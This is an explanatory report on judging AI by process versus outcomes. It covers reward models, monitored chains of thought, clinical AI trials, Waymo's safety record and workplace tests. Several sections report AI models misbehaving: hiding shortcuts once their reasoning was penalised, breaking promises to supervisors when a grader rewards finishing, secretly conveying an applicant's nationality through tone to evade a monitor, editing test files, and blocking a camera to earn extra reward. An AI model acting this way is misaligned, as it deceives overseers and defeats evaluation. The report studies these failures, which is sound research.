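The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, then abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. Outside mathematics, it is hard to say what counts as one step. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. For example, a mathematician might try an approach that fails but shows her why another will work, and a grader could reasonably mark the failed attempt as correct or incorrect. Finally, DeepSeek found that scoring steps with a learned model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so the developers would have to keep retraining the grader.

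DeepSeek used simple rules to reward reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version of the model, R1-Zero, earned rewards for a right answer or working code, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage even for judging final results, so it objected partly to graders that a model can fool, and not only to scoring steps.

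*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then added a process reward for reasoning in one language. This made the text easier to read, and DeepSeek accepted a slight drop in performance in exchange. DeepSeek used learned rewards based on people's preferences only in a late stage that also covered general tasks.

DeepSeek's experience is one company's failed early attempt, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But later papers describe similar problems. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step-level grader's scores can exploit the grader's quirks without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that these graders typically fail on mathematics problems harder than those in the standard datasets. The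 graders also did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

Researchers have kept developing step-level reward models anyway, and some newer ones write out their reasons before scoring a step. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step-level reward models to biological protocols and describes others for science and medicine. But according to *PRO-Step* (2026), most of this research concerns formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is right. *PRO-Step* studies models that look up documents, so its grader also has to check whether the retrieved passages support each step.

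Human labels are expensive, so many developers now generate step labels automatically. A common method is to run a model from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If it does so in 10 of 100 runs that start from the mistaken step "4 × 6 = 26", that step scores 0.1. Developers of agents do something similar when they estimate an action's value from the eventual result. The training method is still called process supervision even though its labels come from outcomes.

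*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tries to avoid learned graders by having a program check each step against a declared specification, such as the type of data it must return. Flattery is less likely to affect a program's grade than a model's. But it is easier for a program to check that a step returned a date than to check that the agent looked up the right one.

### Penalising what a model writes

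Developers can also use a model's chain of thought as a process measure and penalise the model when it writes about cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes one small training run in which the grader could see the written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

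If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model cheated more.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking is weaker, since reinforcement learning can increase hacking without any penalty on reasoning. The result also comes from only one small run, and other models may respond differently.

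Written reasoning can still be useful evidence despite this result. At the start of the run, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so a reader would have had a good chance of noticing them. An evaluator who relies on a chain of thought therefore needs to know whether the developer has trained on it.

She should also know how well the model can control what it writes there. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

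### Models that learn to side with the grader

A model rewarded only for results may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

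The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader:

1. They chose a harmless matter of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes.
3. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
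4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their style.

If *R*₁ is the rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them and *R*₂ is the rate when users do, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = ln[*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)].

A positive Δ means that the model favors the grader's preference over users'. The documents described both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users shared it. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

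The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified that party correctly. It worked less well for a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. This may be because the original model already favoured the grader.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. How the versions chose among those other parties changed comparatively little, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

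Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
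| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing who wanted what roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The documents therefore made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, rather than making it more dishonest.

A test of the late version's honesty could be very misleading. If the model believed that the grader wanted honesty, it would keep its promise 91% of the time, and an evaluator might conclude that it was trustworthy. But it would usually break its promise to someone it thought was grading only the finished job. An outcome score can be accurate for the test and still predict little about other situations.

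Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking. Their o3 results fit that explanation, but they had no comparable training run that used process rewards. A model could also learn to score well with a grader that checks its steps, or with a monitor that reads its reasoning. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the o3 versions they studied had not gone through the safety training that the released model received.

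Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests. When the researchers swapped the grader's preferred coding style, the share of solutions in that style changed by 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the share changed by 2 points for the original and 15 for the version that had learned to cheat. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one behaviour.

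*Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to cheat depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the causes of misaligned traits.

The newest models may cheat less. In June 2026, METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. By December, Cawley (2026) was reporting in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating is good for users, but it doesn't show whether those models are less reward-seeking. A model that seeks the grader's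 approval will also stop cheating if it predicts that the grader will notice.

### Rewarding steps for their foreseen merit

Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped to avoid such problems by rewarding decisions that look sensible before anyone knows the results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it.

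In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose each action *a* in a situation *s* to maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected later rewards.

An early action can therefore pay off by making a later reward easier to get. Under MONA, the model learns to maximise

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

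In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. If the task were to find the largest number in a list, the model could write ten correct tests whose answer is always 5, then a program that always returns 5.

Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned this kind of trick, earning high rewards but doing badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, so a developer who compared the two by their training rewards would have picked the model that wrote worse programs.

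Both methods used the same step-level rewards, so scoring each step was not enough to prevent the cheating. MONA prevented it by keeping the reward for passing the tests from influencing how the model wrote them.

In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

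The ordinary model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions were better than would have been possible without using the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the model praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had "very little disposable income". The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

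The penalty was probably not the cause here, although the result resembles the Google run. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. The reward for correct loan decisions seems to have been enough to produce this behavior. Reading only the rewritten applications would have missed the problem, but changing the nationality and checking the decision revealed it.

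The third experiment was a simulated game in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. An agent that blocked the camera could earn a second point, enough to offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used its success as the approval score. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Many developers label steps automatically in a similar way, by continuing from a step and checking the answer. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA.

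MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA can also prevent good work that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by how good they looked would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and suggested monitoring for cheating instead.

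The MONA experiments were small. The language tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve. The results show that MONA can remove a particular incentive to cheat, but not how much it would reduce the ability of a model that works for hours.

These experiments also don't show that an overseer's approval is a good way to evaluate finished work. In the programming task, the approval score for the tests measured only whether each test was correct, so it would have given full marks to ten tests whose answer is always 5. Training on that score was still safe under MONA because the model gained nothing at that step by making the tests easy.

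## Trials and deployment records that count results

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps is to give it real work and measure what happens to the people affected. Medical researchers have begun to do this, though many of their trials measure only an intermediate outcome, such as better diagnosis. Driverless cars have a larger record of final outcomes, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles and companies must report their crashes.

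### Doctors who could ask GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 American physicians. Each spent an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as Google, and the rest had only their usual sources. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

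For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and the next steps they would take. They could earn up to 12 points per case for the findings and only 2 for the final diagnosis, so the main endpoint was largely a process measure. Goh and colleagues chose this scoring because they considered diagnostic accuracy a shallow measure on its own.

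The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a moderate benefit remains possible. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) also included no effect.

GPT-4 alone did much better, with a median of 92%. Its estimated lead over the physicians without it was 16 points (2 to 30). The comparison used only 18 answers from the model, three for each case, and the researchers had refined their prompt beforehand, while the physicians using GPT-4 had to write their own. The scoring also favoured thorough writing, as the R-IDEA rubric for clinical notes does, so GPT-4's lead in diagnosis may have been smaller.

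Two related trials changed the set-up but kept the same kind of endpoint. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through the case with the physician. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 physicians questions about how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. Both trials graded written answers to written cases, so they can't show whether a patient would have been better off.

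### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model during real visits. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult sends the officers' notes to GPT-4o as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. They must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but they don't have to follow it.

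*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with it. When called eight days after their visit, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group's. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

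Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* recalls that the study felt like a turning point for people who had waited years for evidence about AI and health outcomes. But the headline figures counted errors in records, which were only loosely related to how patients felt. The published error reductions imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the call said they felt better. Many primary care illnesses clear up without good treatment, and an omission such as a missing follow-up plan may do no harm within a week.

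The raters also saw only what the officers had written. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping. When GPT-4.1 replaced physicians as the rater, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, since a language model had also advised the officers on their notes.

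One of the study's outcome measures, how many patients sought care elsewhere, could have been even more misleading. The figure was 7.9% among patients who had received inappropriate drugs and 12.3% among those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because patients who want antibiotics for a cold are satisfied when they get them. A manager who judged officers by this measure could end up rewarding bad prescribing.

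A second trial at Penda, published in 2026, made patients' health the main endpoint. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and analysed results for 9,347 patients. OpenAI had funded the first study and helped analyse it, but had no role in designing or analysing this one.

Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases were failures without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

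The odds ratios in the table compare patients seen with and without AI Consult and are adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. A ratio above 1 favours the tool in the first three rows, and a ratio below 1 favours it in the last two.

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
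| Correct antibiotic use for patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The notes clearly improved, but the trial did not establish any benefit to patients' health. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds of failure were still 23% lower with the tool, probably because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 90 patients with the tool and 585 without it, while another contributed 1,088 with it and 401 without. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures". Eight more treatments failed in the AI group, though a reader could easily take NPR's phrase to mean that fewer did.

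Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

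The tool may also have had little effect because officers often did not follow its advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and judged 92% to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers had fully followed only 19.5%. The model is also old, and a newer one might give better advice.

Fourteen days is too short to reveal some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, he might have recovered from the cold and counted as a treatment success.

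The trial did find a small financial benefit. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, and the language model cost $0.04 per patient. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the $0.04 excludes the other costs of running the system.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions in its headline and no significant change for patients in the line below. Both statements are accurate, but someone who reads only the headline would learn the process result and miss the outcome.

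### Breast screening with fewer readings

In standard European breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need both. Its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. This reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

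A system can find more cancers at screening without making women healthier, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main endpoint was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the results. The table uses the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

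| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI screening would be acceptable if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI screening met this standard. The trial did not establish a reduction, although ecancer says that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%. The difference was 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women and could easily be chance.

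The trial is still strong evidence for handing part of the work to software. Radiologists did far less reading, the rate of false alarms stayed about the same, and a large rise in missed cancers is unlikely. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show how the software would do alone.

The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. AI screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may have become dangerous later, so finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those, which doctors call overdiagnosis, would have led to treatment the women didn't need.

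Overdiagnosis raises sensitivity, because every harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra cancers point to a real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But small invasive cancers can also grow too slowly to cause harm. The next round of screening could provide better evidence. If AI mainly found cancers early, doctors should then find fewer in the AI group.

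Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that none of MASAI's three main analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. Even so, MASAI went further in measuring patient outcomes than most screening trials of AI. In one colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The trial did not measure how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

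Sánchez also describes a before-and-after study of doctors working without the software. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics adopted AI. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall. But if relying on AI does weaken doctors' skills, some of the harm could look like a benefit in a trial that only compares assisted with unassisted doctors, because the unassisted doctors would do worse than they once did.

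### Driverless cars: few crashes and a closed freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compiles its own safety record, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, and compares them with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). In an earlier update quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo estimated that its cars had been in 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been.

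The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. This figure and Waymo's 82% cover different periods and kinds of crash, so the gap doesn't mean that either is wrong.

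The researchers had to clean the crash data extensively before making the comparison. Companies have to report minor incidents that human drivers usually don't, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) says the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes as duplicates, incidents off public roads or not real crashes. Companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so even the independent check depended on a figure from the company.

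Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS findings but objects that human drivers are a poor standard, since they injure and kill so many people. This objection supports a stricter standard for driverless cars, not a preference for human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets.

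California was responding to how the cars drove, while Waymo's figures count crashes. The closure incidents don't add to that count if the cars hit nothing, even though a car that drives into a work zone could kill someone. The crash rate also combines all the places where Waymo operates, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had a much lower crash rate than human drivers overall, but a higher one in Austin.

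Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few for a reliable comparison with the death rate on American roads, which is a little over one per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet would have about three deaths on average over Waymo's total distance. At half that rate, it would have one or two. Chance could easily produce either number at either rate.

A rare disaster is even harder to detect. Suppose a software fault causes a pile-up that kills 20 people once every billion miles. That fault alone would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, more than the total rate for human drivers. The chance of seeing no such pile-up in 271 million miles is

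*e*^(−0.271) ≈ 0.76.

About three times in four, the record would contain no sign of the fault. Even if the pile-up happened, the count of injury crashes would rise by only one. A human driver's mistake usually involves one car, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day.

The incidents in which Waymo's cars entered closed roads are useful as an early warning, but they are weak evidence about how Waymo compares with human drivers. People also enter closed roads, and a handful of incidents can't show whether Waymo's cars do it more often per mile.

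### Two tied models on real work

Most people who give work to AI want something they can use, such as a report or a chart. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But when Epoch graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. An employer who relied only on the index would have had no reason to prefer either.

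*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round of the test in October. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. OpenAI's next model therefore did no better on Epoch's work, even though it scored higher on the index.

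A single index can hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject for the October models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points above Fable 5.1, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Most benchmarks also use tasks that are easy to grade, while much of Epoch's work calls for judgement about what matters. Hong found that models struggled to pick out the key findings and relied on their first attempts.

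The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra seems very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This fits Epoch's results, but it is one commentator's impression, not an experimental finding.

The 17-point gap may not carry over to other employers. Epoch is one organisation with its own standards, and its staff graded the finished work, not whether anyone made better decisions by using it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law, biology and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). A law firm and a software company could therefore have good reason to choose different models.

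## How a misleading score leads to the wrong decision about delegating a task

Delegating a task to an AI system means letting it do the work with a stated amount of human checking, which can range from a doctor reading every answer to no checking at all. People who decide against delegating often rely on a process score, and their argument usually has four steps:

1. The system scored badly on the prescribed method.
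2. Good results depend on that method.
3. The people who do the task now get better results.
4. The task should therefore stay with people.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let a model suggest diagnoses in its emergency department, and the model has failed 80% of the questions in a test of differential diagnosis. This result supports step 1, but only weakly if the test used all-or-nothing scoring, because the model may have listed most of the right conditions for each question it failed.

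Step 2 needs evidence that a poor list leads to worse care. The hospital could start by checking how often the model reached the right diagnosis after its list had failed. If it was right about as often as in other cases, the list score is of little use for predicting whether the diagnosis is right.

Step 3 needs scores from people on the same cases under the same rule. Evaluators often don't have them, and Brodeur and colleagues note that most studies of language models for diagnosis and treatment have not compared the models with physicians. The hospital should also compare the model with whoever would otherwise do the work. At four in the morning, that may be a tired junior doctor, or there may be nobody available for several hours.

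Even if the first three steps are sound, step 4 doesn't follow, because the hospital could give the model only part of the task. Suppose doctors miss the right diagnosis in 10% of cases and the model misses it in 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss it in only 2% of cases. A doctor who reads the model's list after writing her own could correct many of her mistakes, if she recognises the right diagnosis when she sees it and doesn't abandon a correct one because of the model's list.

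### How one score became a warning

Rao and colleagues reported failure rates that often exceeded 80% on differential diagnosis, counting as a failure any question "not answered fully correctly". Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, made a stronger claim in its press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, which said that all the models failed to produce an "appropriate" differential more than 80% of the time. A list with four of the five right conditions is not fully correct, but many doctors would call it appropriate.

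A model can fail under the study's rule without missing the diagnosis, but some headlines then left out the list altogether. Becker's Hospital Review ran *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*, although the article itself correctly describes a failure to generate a list. Euronews ran *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026), and the headline of Business Standard's *Relying on AI for health advice?* (Rai, 2026) included the claim that "80% early diagnoses go wrong".

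The OECD runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. One AI-generated entry, *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), says that chatbots gave "incorrect medical diagnoses in over 80% of cases" when they had incomplete information. It classifies the study as an incident in which AI harmed people's health, although the study used written teaching cases and involved no patients. The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views, but a researcher who used it to count medical harms would wrongly include this study.

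The press release may also have overstated the models' accuracy on final diagnoses. It says every model was right more than 90% of the time, whereas Iraola Iribarren gives a range from about 60% to over 90%. The higher figure may include partial credit, which the 80% failure rate does not.

In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, Marc Succi, the study's senior author, concludes from the findings that AI is suitable for low-risk tasks such as note-taking and billing, but not for suggesting tests or diagnoses without a physician's oversight. He considers the key issue to be "whether it reasons reliably with uncertain data", not whether it sometimes gets the answer right.

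That is step 2 of the argument, and the study can't establish it because the models received the next set of results even if their lists were poor. It can't establish step 3 either, because Rao and colleagues say their results are not a comparison with clinicians. Succi's advice may still be sensible, since nobody should let a model diagnose patients unsupervised before testing it in real care, but that would be just as true if the failure rate had been 20%.

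### The same argument from a high score

A high score can lead to the opposite mistake. A manager may decide that the system should take over because it did better than people on a test and the manager believes good results depend on what the test measures.

The study by Brodeur and colleagues could easily encourage this mistake. o1-preview had a median score of 89% on five written cases about managing patients. In an earlier study, physicians with their usual resources scored 34%, and those who could also use GPT-4 scored 41%. Michigan Public covered the part of the study by Brodeur and colleagues that used emergency-room records, under the headline *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

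*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the study, argues that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and the physicians "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority". One possible reason is that the scoring rewarded enumeration rather than reasoning. If graders award points for each sensible action, a model that lists twenty will outscore a physician who writes down only the four she would take.

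Good results also depend on who uses the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Tested alone, the language models identified relevant conditions in about 95% of cases. But people who used them to work out what was wrong would have done at least as well with an online search or their own judgement.

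Brodeur and colleagues call their emergency-room experiment a proof of concept and do not recommend handing diagnosis over to the model. They ask for trials in real care, with hospitals monitoring safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. Brodeur also pointed out that a model could get the diagnosis right but suggest unnecessary tests that might harm the patient. At least one outlet, TechTarget, kept this caution in its headline, *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work*. Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use for the technology was to flag when a doctor might be going in the wrong direction.

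One team therefore reported an 80% failure rate and the other reported better performance than physicians, yet both wanted physicians to stay in charge. The best reason for that advice is that neither team had tested what happens to patients when a hospital uses the model.

### A threshold that picks the worse system

An example with invented numbers shows how much harm relying on a process score can do. A clinic tests two systems on the same 1,000 cases. The process score is the percentage of cases in which the system took every required step, and a failure is a case in which it recommended the wrong treatment.

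| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Process score | 95 | 60 |
| Failures before review | 180 | 100 |
| Failures that reviewers catch | 30% | 50% |
| Failures left after review | 126 | 50 |

The clinic requires a process score of at least 80, so it chooses A. But at least 130 of A's 180 failures happened in cases where it followed every step, since it skipped a step in only 50 cases. B skipped a step in 400 cases and still recommended the right treatment in at least 300 of them.

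A doctor reviews every recommendation before the patient receives it. A's explanations follow the expected format and read well, so reviewers catch only 30% of its errors. B's explanations are patchy, which makes reviewers check more carefully, and they catch half. The number of failures left is

failures before review × (1 − share caught),

which gives 180 × 0.7 = 126 for A and 100 × 0.5 = 50 for B.

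Choosing A therefore leaves 76 more patients with the wrong treatment. If reviewers caught half of A's errors, as they do with B's, 90 would remain uncaught. So 40 of the 76 extra uncaught errors come from A's higher error rate, and the other 36 come from reviewers trusting its explanations too much. Reviewers would have to catch 72% of A's errors to make it as safe as B.

The clinic also needs to know how many cases its staff would fail without either system. If they would fail 120 of the 1,000, A with review is slightly worse than no AI, while B with review would prevent 70 failures. A clinic that tested only B and rejected it for its process score would lose that benefit.

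These totals count all failures as equally harmful. A would be the better choice if B's remaining errors were, on average, more than about 2.5 times as harmful as A's. The example also assumes that reviewers never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Do well-written explanations hide errors?

The catch rates in the example are invented, but real reviewers also miss many errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

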